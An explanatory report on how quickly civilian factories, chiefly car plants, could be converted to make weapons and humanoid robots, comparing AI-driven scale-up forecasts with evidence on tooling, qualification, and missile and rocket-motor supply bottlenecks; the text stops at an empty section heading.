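# Converting Civilian Factories to Weapons Production, and What Superhuman Design Could Add

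## What converting a factory means and what it can save

Industrial conversion is the use of an existing civilian plant, workforce or supply chain to make military goods. Governments consider it when they need far more weapons within a year or two and a new arms plant may take longer than that to build. The United States is in this position now that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have depleted its stocks of shells and missiles. In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that rebuilding American missile stocks would take one to five years, with Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot air-defence missiles among the slowest. Cancian said existing missile plants can supply some of the extra output, but the highest production rates require new plants, which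 manufacturers fear building because orders could end in two years.

The Pentagon has turned to General Motors and Ford for help, as the consultant Byron Winn notes in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Why Automakers Can’t Easily Pivot to Weapons Production* (2026). The most obvious saving from converting an existing factory is construction time. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, while an American car plant can retool for a different product in six to ten months. Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. In China a new factory usually takes ten to twelve months and sometimes only six to nine, so conversion saves much less time there. These figures come from cars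 and robots. Converting a plant to weapons production is unlikely to be quicker, because the plant must handle explosives and satisfy military inspectors.

### The parts of a factory

The time a conversion saves depends on which parts of the old factory the new product can use. Any other buildings, machines and tooling it needs must be built or bought before production can start.

| Part of the factory | What happens to it when the product changes |
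|---|---|
| Building and power supply | Stay, if the floor, the ceiling height and the electrical supply suit the new product |
| General-purpose machines: lathes, milling machines and others that can make many different parts | Stay, if the new parts are within their size and precision |
| Dedicated tooling: dies, jigs, fixtures and special machines made for one part | Goes, apart from what engineers can rework |
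| Workers | Stay, after retraining |
| Production engineers, who plan each step of manufacture and keep the line running | Stay, and begin by planning the new line |
| Suppliers | Some stay, but the weapon's special parts need others |

Dedicated tooling causes most of the difficulty in converting a factory. A die is a shaped block that presses metal into one form, and a jig or fixture holds one particular part in place while a tool works on it. The die for a car door can make only that door. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Special Tooling* (1996) defines its category as jigs, dies, moulds, gauges and similar items that can't be used for other parts without substantial alteration. "Dedicated tooling" is slightly broader because it includes special machines, which the regulation's definition excludes.

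Tesla kept the building and the staff but replaced almost everything else when it recently converted a car line at its own plant in Fremont, California, to make a robot of its own design. In May 2026 the company stopped making the Model S and Model X there to free the line for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told investors in April that the company would dismantle the entire line and install new equipment, including the wiring and test systems, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that workers and engineers from the old line moved to the robot programme, along with dozens more from the Model Y.

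Tooling may not carry over to a new product even when it closely resembles the old one. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) describes a plant at Mesquite, Texas, for which General Dynamics proposed to buy equipment for an older 155mm artillery shell and adapt it to a newer one that is slightly heavier and longer. The Army agreed because the equipment was already available and adapting it looked faster than ordering new. It issued the contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 the plant had not made one shell body that met the specification. The tooling may not be the whole explanation, since officials at another ammunition plant complained to the inspectors about the contractor's maintenance and timeliness. Mesquite was also a new arms plant, not a converted civilian one. Still, the Army had advertised it as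 a line that could change between calibres with very little work. According to the U.S. Army's *People and progress*, the Army continues to want such lines elsewhere so that the same space and workforce can make several munitions.

Converting a factory can also require redirecting its suppliers. Winn argues that the big industrial firms of the 1940s often owned every stage of production, from raw materials to the finished product, and could redirect all of it, whereas a carmaker today depends on many tiers of outside companies that it cannot easily redirect. By this argument, Ford could agree to build tanks and then fail to find suppliers for all the parts. Winn gives no figures, but Lambert describes a milder form of the problem in the Fremont conversion, where some suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes rose.

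### Three degrees of conversion

"Conversion" covers arrangements that place very different demands on a plant. In the least demanding, a civilian factory makes parts for a prime contractor, the company that holds the contract for a whole weapon and assembles it from suppliers' parts. One example is General Motors' plan to build Patriot parts for Lockheed Martin, which Ruberry (2026) reported in September in *GM to build Patriot missile parts for Lockheed Martin*. The prime contractor keeps the design and final assembly, so the civilian factory only has to learn to make a few components. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, recommends this role for civilian firms when the weapon is a fighter aircraft, a warship or an advanced missile.

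In a more ambitious conversion, the civilian plant makes a whole existing weapon. It must then source every part and work from someone else's drawings, which were made with different machines in mind. Wanek would reserve this for simple equipment that a large war would consume in quantity, such as wheeled vehicles, small-calibre ammunition, small arms and commercial drones. Wanek thinks that producing the most complex modern weapons on converted lines alone may be impractical or even impossible.

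The remaining option is to redesign the weapon to suit the plant. This is a form of design for manufacture, which means choosing a product's shape, materials and tolerances to suit the processes that will make it. Chrysler did this in the Second World War when it built a tank engine from five of its existing six-cylinder motors. Wanek points out that widely available commercial parts may not meet military standards, so the designer may have to give up some capability to produce more weapons. Wanek adds that the weapon's original designers have to accept repeated changes. A redesigned weapon may also need new testing, which uses up some of the time saved by working with familiar machines and parts.

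In a looser kind of conversion, makers of small motors, cameras and batteries keep making the same products, and a weapon maker buys them. The best-known result is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera, often as a single-use weapon. Denain and Rivière note that FPV production rose to more than two million a year because of the war in Ukraine, and that it started in artisan workshops without conventional factories. These workshops buy civilian parts at civilian prices, assemble them and add the military payload. This counts as conversion because a civilian supply chain takes on a military use, but it is poor evidence of what a car plant could do.

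### From the decision to full output

Four steps separate the decision from full output, and they overlap in practice: design, machines and tooling, qualification, and ramp-up.

The first step is to design both the weapon and the process for making it. Production engineers have to plan which machine makes which part, in what order, and how to lay out the factory floor. An existing weapon already has drawings, but the production plan has to suit the new plant. Conversion therefore saves little work at this stage, and redesigning the weapon adds more.

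A converted plant needs no new building, but the large saving comes from reusing general-purpose machines, because the plant doesn't have to wait for new ones. During American rearmament before Pearl Harbor, Wanek writes, new machine tools took six to twelve months to arrive, and contractors often did not order them until the main contract was final. A converted plant still needs dedicated tooling as much as a new one does.

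Qualification is the set of tests and approvals that a part, process or weapon must pass before the military accepts it. A civilian plant cannot skip it, and may well find it harder than an arms maker would because it has never done it before. Winn argues that the military cannot really waive many of these requirements for precision weapons, and that they can lengthen a programme considerably even when the physical production works, but does not estimate by how much. The obvious remedy is to qualify the plant before the emergency. Winn recommends approving second suppliers in advance, and Wanek discusses a proposal in the House of Representatives to spend $131 million on a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a group of commercial companies that would stand ready to switch to defence work. Wanek thinks that sum is too small to have a lasting effect on capacity.

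Ramp-up is the period between the first accepted unit and the planned rate of output. It is easy to overlook because announcements tend to focus on the start of production. At Fremont, Musk expected to go from the last car to the first robot in about four months. Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that, more than five months after the cars stopped, Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the new line and begun early production. Musk then thought it would take another year, perhaps longer, to reach the line's planned rate of a million robots a year, or roughly 20,000 a week. In August the plant was making several hundred a week, mostly for Tesla's own testing and training. Ramp-up can also be slow for products a company knows well. Tesla had been building vehicles for years, but its Cybertruck took more than a year to get from first production to meaningful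 volume.

Together, these figures suggest that conversion can save roughly 14 to 18 months. A new Western plant that takes two years to build and one more to ramp up reaches full output in three years. An existing plant that takes six to ten months to retool, with the same ramp-up, reaches it in 18 to 22 months. Both routes also need time for qualification, which these totals leave out. The ramp-up figure comes from one company's forecast about robots, so the estimate should carry little weight as a prediction for any particular weapon. It does show that the saving comes before production starts, since a converted plant makes its first unit much sooner but then increases output at about the same rate as a new one.

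All of this assumes that the parts arrive. A weapon needs every one of its parts, so the scarcest part, the bottleneck, limits how many weapons can be completed. Extra capacity for any other part only adds to unused stock. Musk said production of Optimus, which has about 10,000 different parts, would go "as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part".

Dividing the supply of each part by the number needed for one weapon shows how many weapons that part allows, and the lowest result is the limit on production. Denain and Rivière do this calculation for humanoid robots. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year but only about three million planetary reducers, precision gearboxes that reduce a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Each robot in their calculation needs six reducers, which caps production at 500,000 robots a year.

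The US Army wanted 100,000 155mm artillery shells a month by October 2025 but was making 36,000 in March 2026. It hopes to be able to fill and pack 140,000 a month by December 2027, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). But the three plants other than Mesquite that make the steel bodies would supply only 71,000 a month even if they all met their targets, and two of them were behind, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Unless the Army finds another source of bodies, about half of the filling capacity will go unused, and converting a car factory to fill shells would not increase output.

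### Where opinion divides

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much of a civilian plant can be reused to make weapons. Early estimates for the American car industry in the Second World War ranged from 15 to 50 percent of its plant capacity, with the carmakers' own figures near the bottom. The share for a modern car line may be higher or lower depending on the weapon. They also disagree about whether better design would save the most time in the production line and its tooling, in the bottleneck part, or in the weapon itself. The answer matters more if superhuman design arrives, meaning engineering design by AI that is better and much faster than that of the best human teams. Denain and Rivière's estimate of six to ten months for retooling excludes that possibility and assumes ordinary engineers and managers throughout.

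One view is that existing factories can switch to weapons within months when the need is great enough. Todd makes a similar argument about robots in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggesting that converted car plants could be making a billion robots a year in perhaps under five years. Another view is that serious weapons depend on processes, parts and approvals that civilian industry lacks, so a country will need new plants anyway, and AI would help most by getting them built and running sooner. A third is that the weapon should change to fit the factory, and that superhuman design would save the most time by finding weapons that civilian machines, parts and workers can already make.

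## The view that existing factories can switch within months

Most people who expect conversion to be this fast are AI researchers, and they usually write about converting car plants to make robots. They treat weapons as secondary or do not mention them. They start with robots because robots can help build more factories, so a country that had them early could go on to outproduce its rivals in everything else, including weapons. The idea of using car plants for war is much older. In 1940, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed building aircraft in Detroit's car plants. The newer argument adds AI that plans and manages far better than people do.

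The AI researcher Carl Shulman set out an early version of this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Shulman supposed that AI had already overtaken human experts at intellectual work and asked how it could then change the physical world. The robot industry made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, too few to help much, while the car industry made more than 60 million vehicles a year and took in over $2 trillion. Shulman estimated that converted car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they turned out the same weight of machinery as before.

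Shulman also proposed a way to address the shortage of skilled workers. An untrained person would wear a headset and a smartphone, and the AI would watch through the camera and direct each movement. Shulman argued that even in an advanced factory, people spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it working with their hands. AI would make the decisions, and people who had lost office jobs to it could provide additional manual labor. If this worked, it would shorten retraining the workforce and planning the new line, two of the slower jobs in any conversion.

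### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated how many robots the world's car factories could make if they were converted. They make about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that converted factories would produce half as many kilograms of robots as they had of cars. That gives 844 million robots a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion. If a robot weighs 100 kg, the result is 675 million, or 1.35 billion if the factories produce as many kilograms as before. The arithmetic is therefore right to an order of magnitude, and Todd claims no more precision than that.

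The weak point is the use of weight to stand for manufacturing capacity. One reader objected that a humanoid robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram takes more work. Another suggested doubling the work per kilogram. Todd agreed that a factor of two was reasonable, though he noted that lighter parts may be easier to make. The article now includes this factor as the 50 percent conversion rate. A third reader thought the gap was small because cars and robots both use batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors.

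A factor of two may be enough for the robot as a whole, but it is much too small for some of the parts. Making a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 times the world's current output of planetary reducers, on Denain and Rivière's figures. They think a sudden surge in demand could raise that output 10 to 30 times by 2030. The large amount of steel that car plants handle does not mean they can make up the difference.

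Tesla's conversion of a car line at Fremont to make robots is the nearest thing to a test of this view. Tesla removed the old line in 46 days, according to the Taiwanese news service 台灣產經新聞網 in *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線* (2026). The new equipment includes a production line from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for batteries, actuators (the units that move the robot's joints) and other components, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Tesla would not have needed so many new lines if a robot's parts were as close to a car's as the argument assumes. Musk said in July that the work was quite unlike making cars.

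Lithium looks like a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière put the world's battery production at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2 kilowatt-hours each for a billion robots a year. At the 0.3 kilowatts Todd quotes for Tesla's Optimus, that battery would last six or seven hours. The robots would use every battery the world makes, leaving none for cars or phones. Todd passed on a suggestion that their batteries would need far more lithium, ten times the world's present output.

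Readers also pointed out that people would still buy cars. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots, which barely changes an estimate this rough. On maintenance, one reader calculated that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and could cost more than twice its purchase price to maintain. Todd had expected a robot with a three-year life to need few repairs, but conceded that the true cost of the hardware might be double the original estimate. The article now includes annual maintenance costs of a third of the purchase price. This makes robots more expensive to run but doesn't change how many a plant can build.

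Todd bases the "under 5 years" on the Second World War, when car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years", rather than on this arithmetic, and adds that it could take much longer. Going from Todd's figure of 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years would require output to grow tenfold every year. The wartime booms that Denain and Rivière measured were slower. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, tank production about 4.5-fold, and synthetic rubber production, which began from almost nothing, 4.65-fold. At the rate for rubber, 10,000 robots a year would become about 22 million a year after five years.

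Todd accepts that the wartime economy did not quite sustain tenfold growth for that long, but expects early profit margins of 90 percent or more to attract enormous investment. If car plants turn out to be no use, Todd estimates that it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion by doubling every year. Sceptics expect something similar. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. A reader of Todd's article estimated 20 years, arguing that the flow of materials and parts, rather than the factory, usually limits how fast production can grow.

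### With superintelligence in charge

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered Todd with two guesses. In the first, people run everything and treat robots as the key to winning a war. Annual robot output rises about tenfold each year and reaches a billion in five years. He based this on combat aircraft production in the Second World War, which he thought had grown tenfold within one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. But two years of tenfold growth followed by three of doubling would raise output from 10,000 robots a year to 8 million, far short of a billion.

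Denain and Rivière reach a similar figure by looking at factories and parts. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, with ordinary people in charge. They would expect more than 15 million only if things went unusually well.

Kokotajlo's second guess assumes superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task, and a government willing to waive its rules. The AI would study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and SpaceX and produce a plan for refitting existing factories within a week. The refit would take six months and yield about a million robots a year. Output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence, so after growing 100-fold in the first six months, it would have to grow 1,000-fold in the next six.

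The support for this is an analogy between companies. Kokotajlo thought SpaceX moved about five times as fast as Blue Origin, although both build rockets under the same physical limits, and that superintelligence should outdo ordinary managers by at least as much. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up was plausible, and the article gives a range of two to ten. Dividing five years by five gives one year, but any error in the five-year estimate carries over. The analogy also compares firms that build up their own plants over many years, so it provides little evidence of how fast either could refit someone else's.

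*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario about AI taking over the economy, gives much lower numbers than Kokotajlo's own guess. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028 the United States and China each set up special economic zones, where the government waives red tape and the AI acts as central planner. Many people move there to work for very high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. This rate of 12 million a year is roughly an eightieth of Kokotajlo's guess for the same stage.

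The scenario compares this directly to wartime conversion, when countries switched car factories to making planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to match. The converted plants first make robots, which help build better factories, which then make more advanced robots. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building still more capacity. The AI promises the American military a new set of weapons within a few months, and by 2029 both countries have them in great numbers. The scenario gives reference points for the growth of the robot economy, such as that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, but none for the weapons.

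*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander, another co-author, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Willow Run as its model. The government asked Ford to build this bomber factory, and three years later it was finishing a bomber an hour. The project had almost unlimited money, government backing, talented managers and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects superintelligence to have all of these. Investors would supply the money, fear of China would secure the government's support, and an AI company could buy the plants, since in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three, though Alexander admits to being "skeptical" of that step.

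Willow Run is an odd example of conversion because Ford had to build the factory first. It is better evidence that a carmaker's managers and engineers can get a new plant running. Alexander cites Todd's article for the calculation of how many robots to expect, and Todd credits Shulman with the basic idea. The three estimates are successive versions of one argument, so their agreement adds little to the case.

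The argument has not changed much since. Talking to Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, Kokotajlo still expected an AI company to buy or partner with car factories, but thought that producing so many robots would be more of a bottleneck than teaching AI to control them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. The update means a build-up might begin sooner, but it does not revise the speed of conversion.

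### How fast factories can make more factories

A separate group of estimates starts from economic data. Forethought (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, first asks how much more people could produce under AI direction, before there are many robots. Its answer is about ten times as much, from three factors:

- Better workers, about 2×. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI coaching could bring everyone up to their level.
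- Better-run firms, about 3×. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and AI could plan and organise all of them as well as the best.
- More workers, about 2×. People whose office jobs AI has taken would move to manual work.

The three factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The first two rest on studies that measured performance gaps among real workers and firms, but it is a guess that AI could close those gaps completely. The best firms may also own better machines, which advice can't supply to the others. The third factor is entirely a guess, and it helps only where a factory has spare machines or an unused night shift.

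Forethought then estimates how long a fully automated industry would take to double in size. The doubling time is the value of the industry's capital divided by the value it adds each year, so a factory worth $1 billion that makes $500 million of new factories and machines a year needs two years to reproduce itself. (Forethought prints this fraction upside down, but its worked example is right.) For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives capital of $5.4 billion and value added of $2.6 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an economy that was then worth some $26 trillion. The error does not affect the ratio, which is about two years.

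The rest of the estimate depends on judgement. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out the cost of labour. Accounting for these would lengthen the doubling time. Running day and night would shorten it, and Forethought supposes that AI management would cut it by a further factor of two to four. Forethought gives its estimate as "roughly 1 year or less" in one place and "a few years" in another. A second method, based on how soon a robot could earn back its own cost, also gives about a year, after several corrections as large as the answer. A more basic problem is that using the ratio this way assumes factories can be converted, but manufacturing includes food, medicines and fuel, and a plant that makes those cannot start making machine tools instead.

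*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, deals with much of this using input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other. Binder is a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving and had helped suggest Forethought's ratio. The tables cover 402 American industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. Together they show how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make more of everything, including the robots. Binder finds that, without any new technology, a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

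Binder's account of the first few years is more relevant to conversion, and it describes much slower growth. Today's economy has few autonomous robots, and the machine tools needed to make more are also scarce. Even with human-level AI available from the first day, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Robot output would climb from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

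| Estimate | Measured inputs | Guessed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: a billion robots a year in under five years | Number of cars made | Weight of a robot; share of capacity that carries over; the five years |
| Kokotajlo: a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence | Wartime aircraft output, roughly recalled | How much faster superintelligence would be |
| *AI 2027*: a million robots a month after a year | A car factory's yearly output by weight | That three years of wartime conversion shrink to one |
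| Forethought: tenfold output from AI-directed workers | Differences between workers and between firms | That AI closes them; the gain from extra workers |
| Forethought: doubling in about a year | Value added and capital in US manufacturing | Gain from AI management; that any plant can make capital goods |
| Binder: doubling about once a year | Purchases and equipment of 402 industries | That robots can replace every worker; how much output goes back into growth |

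### When the product is a weapon

Some of the objections are weaker when the converted factories make weapons, chiefly because armies need far fewer than a billion machines. Even if Todd's estimate is a hundred times too high, factories could still make ten million machines a year. Weapons that destroy themselves in use also need little maintenance. Civilian industry already makes small drones in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and they think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

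Todd's method of measuring capacity by weight works even worse for weapons than for robots. The US Army's target of 100,000 artillery shells a month, at roughly 45 kg each, is about 54,000 tonnes a year, or 0.04 percent of the weight of the cars the world makes. A shortage of shell bodies has kept the Army well below that target, though by weight it should be trivial to meet.

Making weapons also slows the growth these forecasts depend on, because a robot can go to work in the next factory, whereas a missile adds nothing to production. A government therefore has to choose between weapons now and more capacity later. In *AI 2027*, the government puts most of the new capacity into growth. Binder calculates that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, including shells and drones. Putting growth first favours a country that can wait for its weapons. A country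 that has already run down its missile stocks would have to divert plants and workers from expanding capacity to replacing the missiles.

AI coaching could still help a car plant's workers learn to assemble a missile, and special economic zones could exempt the plant from some permits. Neither would supply rocket motors or explosives, which car plants have never made, or shorten tests that have to run for a fixed time.

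## The view that weapons will need new plants anyway

Analysts who study missile production mostly expect extra missiles to come from new or enlarged arms plants. Few of them discuss car factories, but their explanations for the slow growth in missile output imply that a spare car plant would not help much. Several of the most prominent analysts work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), including Mark Cancian. He told Federal News Network that after the Cold War the United States expected only short regional wars. It therefore saw no need for large stocks and organised its arms industry to produce efficiently at peacetime rates. Such an industry has little spare capacity anywhere, including among suppliers of parts used only in missiles.

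Manufacturers are now paying for new capacity. Lockheed Martin's *Munitions Acceleration* sets out a plan to build and modernise more than 20 facilities in five states over three years. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, by Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts, puts Lockheed's commitment at more than $9 billion. It also reports that listed companies with new missile agreements spent 31 percent more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though that figure includes some civilian business. The agreements run for up to seven years, which gives a new plant time to pay for itself, so they are weaker evidence of what a government should do if it needs missiles within a year. Even with its building plans, Lockheed has enlisted the carmaker General Motors as a supplier.

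### What a car plant is built to do

Most of the equipment in a car assembly plant makes and paints car bodies. Presses stamp sheet steel into panels, and rows of robots weld the panels together, all with dedicated tooling. The paint shop dips each body in tanks, sprays it and bakes it in long ovens. Workers then fit the engine or battery, the seats and the wiring.

A missile body is a narrow metal or composite tube with very few large panels, so the presses and the paint shop would be of little use in making one. The welding robots can be reprogrammed, but they would need different fixtures and grippers. An engine or gearbox plant would be a better candidate than an assembly plant, because it already cuts metal to fine tolerances.

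Car plants are also built to make far more units than interceptor production requires. A plant that makes 200,000 cars in 250 working days makes 800 a day. Lockheed plans to make 2,000 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year, which would be two and a half days' work at that rate. Automation on the scale of a car plant pays for itself over hundreds of thousands of identical products. For 2,000 a year, a much smaller factory with general-purpose machines is enough. This objection does not apply to artillery shells or small drones, which armies want in far larger numbers.

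Byron Winn, the consultant who wrote about carmakers in Manufacturing Business Technology, thinks that manufacturers spent decades pursuing low cost at the expense of flexibility. Winn adds that American industry now has little idle capacity, and a smaller and more specialised workforce than in the 1940s. Winn concedes that single production lines are often more flexible than they used to be, and that digital models make it easier to change a product, but doubts that this flexibility extends to the whole system of plants and suppliers. No measurements support this judgement, though Tesla's removal of an entire car line at Fremont is some evidence for it.

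Opinions in Washington differ. The Detroit News (2026) described it as unclear whether carmakers could handle the technical sophistication of modern weapons, but reported that CSIS itself had suggested reviving the "Arsenal of Democracy", Franklin Roosevelt's name for wartime industry.

### The parts that limit output

Even a perfect conversion of the body plant would leave a missile without its most specialised parts, because no car plant makes seekers, solid rocket motors or explosives for warheads. The seeker is the sensor in the nose that finds and follows the target. The solid rocket motor is a case packed with solid propellant, with an igniter to light it and a nozzle to direct the hot gas.

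This example uses invented numbers. A converted plant can supply 10,000 missile bodies a year, but other suppliers can provide only 900 seekers and 600 motors. Each missile needs one body, one seeker and one motor.

| Illustration | Bodies | Seekers | Motors | Complete missiles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The converted plant opens | 10,000 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| A second plant converts | 20,000 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
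| Motor output doubles instead | 10,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Seeker output then doubles too | 10,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the first case, 9,400 bodies a year go into storage, and converting a second plant would only increase that number. Doubling motor output raises production by half, because the supply of seekers then becomes the limit.

The Patriot programme faces this problem. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) agreed with the Pentagon to raise its annual capacity for the PAC-3 MSE interceptor from about 600 to 2,000. The extra capacity would be of little use without more seekers, which Boeing makes. In April Boeing (2026) signed a seven-year agreement to triple seeker production. Boeing had raised deliveries by more than 30 percent in 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon, Boeing agree to triple PAC-3 seeker production* (2026). If output grew by 30 percent a year,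 it would triple in a little over four years.

Rocket motors affect many more weapons. *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a CSIS study by Rumbaugh and Karako, lists the obstacles to making more, including unsteady demand and complicated supply chains. The Pentagon expects a little over 2,100 air and missile defence interceptors in 2027 but wants about 5,000 a year, according to SpaceNews' account of the study, *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. The number of American motor makers fell from six to two between 2000 and 2015. New companies have since entered the business, but many have yet to show that they can produce in large lots. Raytheon, which buys motors, and Ursa Major and X-Bow, which want to sell them, paid for the study, and all three would gain from more public spending on motors.

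Adding rocket motor makers may not help if they all buy from the same suppliers. GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying the industry fell from 5,000 to 1,000 in 20 years. In Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026), Chris Kubasik, who runs the motor maker L3Harris, argued that a third or fourth producer would have to "get to the back of the line" for nozzles, igniters and cases. Kubasik has an interest in discouraging competitors, but the data company Govini also found that the two established makers share a handful of suppliers, and that only one company in the United States produces ammonium perchlorate, a main ingredient of the propellant.

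Some parts of a motor are less specialized. Engineers from the arms company Anduril noticed that one of its nozzle suppliers had machines for winding composite material into larger structures. They taught the supplier to make motor cases and then fired motors that used them. L3Harris paid for new tooling at a case supplier, whose monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. These examples suggest that ordinary workshops can relieve some shortages of motor parts, and that the propellant is the hardest part to hand over to them.

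### Tests, secrecy and explosives

Propellant is slow to change because makers balance ten or twelve ingredients to control its strength and how fast it burns. Andy Davis of the motor maker Nammo told Breaking Defense that replacing a single powder with another company's version means redeveloping the formula, then requalifying the propellant and perhaps the motor and the whole missile. Helicon, a small chemical company that hopes to become the second supplier of a common binder, expects to take 18 months to two years after its funding arrives to qualify the product and start deliveries.

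Secrecy adds work for a civilian company. American export rules generally require a firm to get a licence before showing missile drawings to foreign engineers, even its own employees. Classified work also needs cleared staff and secure premises. A carmaker with design offices and suppliers in a dozen countries would have to separate its missile work from the rest of the business.

Safety also affects a plant's layout. Explosives makers spread their work over many small buildings so that an accident in one does not set off the next. General Dynamics has planned a motor plant in Camden, Arkansas, with 16 separate facilities on 270 acres. Their production space totals about 50,000 square feet, less than half a percent of the land. A car plant instead puts thousands of people under one roof. It could make empty motor cases, but filling them would require another site. Even specialists face this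 danger. In October 2025, an explosion killed 16 people at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee, which supplies both of the big American motor makers.

A new arms plant faces the same delays, so they only reduce the share of the total time that conversion could save. Some of the delay comes from policy, which a government could change. Northrop Grumman, the other big maker of solid rocket motors, says the industry has plenty of room to expand but needs longer contracts to justify the investment, according to SpaceNews' *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*.

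### A new source of rocket motors

Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics have been trying to create one of these new sources since August 2024, when Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that the two companies would make motors for GMLRS, a guided rocket that the US Army fires from vehicles. Work was due to begin in 2025 at the General Dynamics site in Camden.

The companies broke ground in April 2025. By October they had finished a critical design review and assembled a full-size motor, with inert material in place of propellant, to check the tooling and assembly process (Lockheed Martin, 2025). They had not yet fired a motor, but they expected the site to be ready for qualification builds in 2026. Lockheed also worried about supplies of nozzles and insulators, and planned to start making nozzles itself.

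Australian Defence Magazine's *Lockheed Martin reaches GMLRS milestones*, published on November 16, 2026, reports that the first test took place only recently. More tests will follow, and the companies plan to qualify the motor in 2027. If they do, qualification will come 29 to 40 months after the announcement, and the ramp-up will come after that.

General Dynamics already made the warheads and motor cases for the same rocket, and Lockheed had been assembling the complete weapon for years. A carmaker starting from nothing would be unlikely to go faster. But construction does not seem to account for most of the time. Eight months passed between the announcement and the ground-breaking, and design, testing and qualification fill much of the rest. An empty civilian building, even one suitable for explosives, would have removed only part of the wait.

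The case also shows that late motors can cancel the time saved by producing missile bodies sooner. By the earlier estimate, even a new plant makes its first products after two years. A new plant begun in August 2024 to make bodies for a missile that depended on this motor would therefore have produced its first bodies before the first qualified motor arrived. Converting an existing factory instead would have saved no time, unless another motor maker had motors to spare.

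Existing motor makers have moved faster than the new venture. L3Harris (2025), which has made GMLRS motors for decades, said in December 2025 that it had increased their output by nearly 80 percent. In October 2026 it opened another plant in Camden, designed to double its capacity (Singsit, 2026, *L3Harris opens Arkansas rocket motor facility to expand GMLRS output*). Lockheed now makes nearly 14,000 of the rockets a year, a rate it reached ahead of schedule and without the new source. The Army wants 19,002 a year from 2030 (Aviation Week, 2026, *U.S. Army Targets Dramatic Rise In GMLRS Production*). This record supports expanding plants that already make the motors, which is quicker than converting a car factory or bringing in a new producer.

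### Knowledge that nobody has written down

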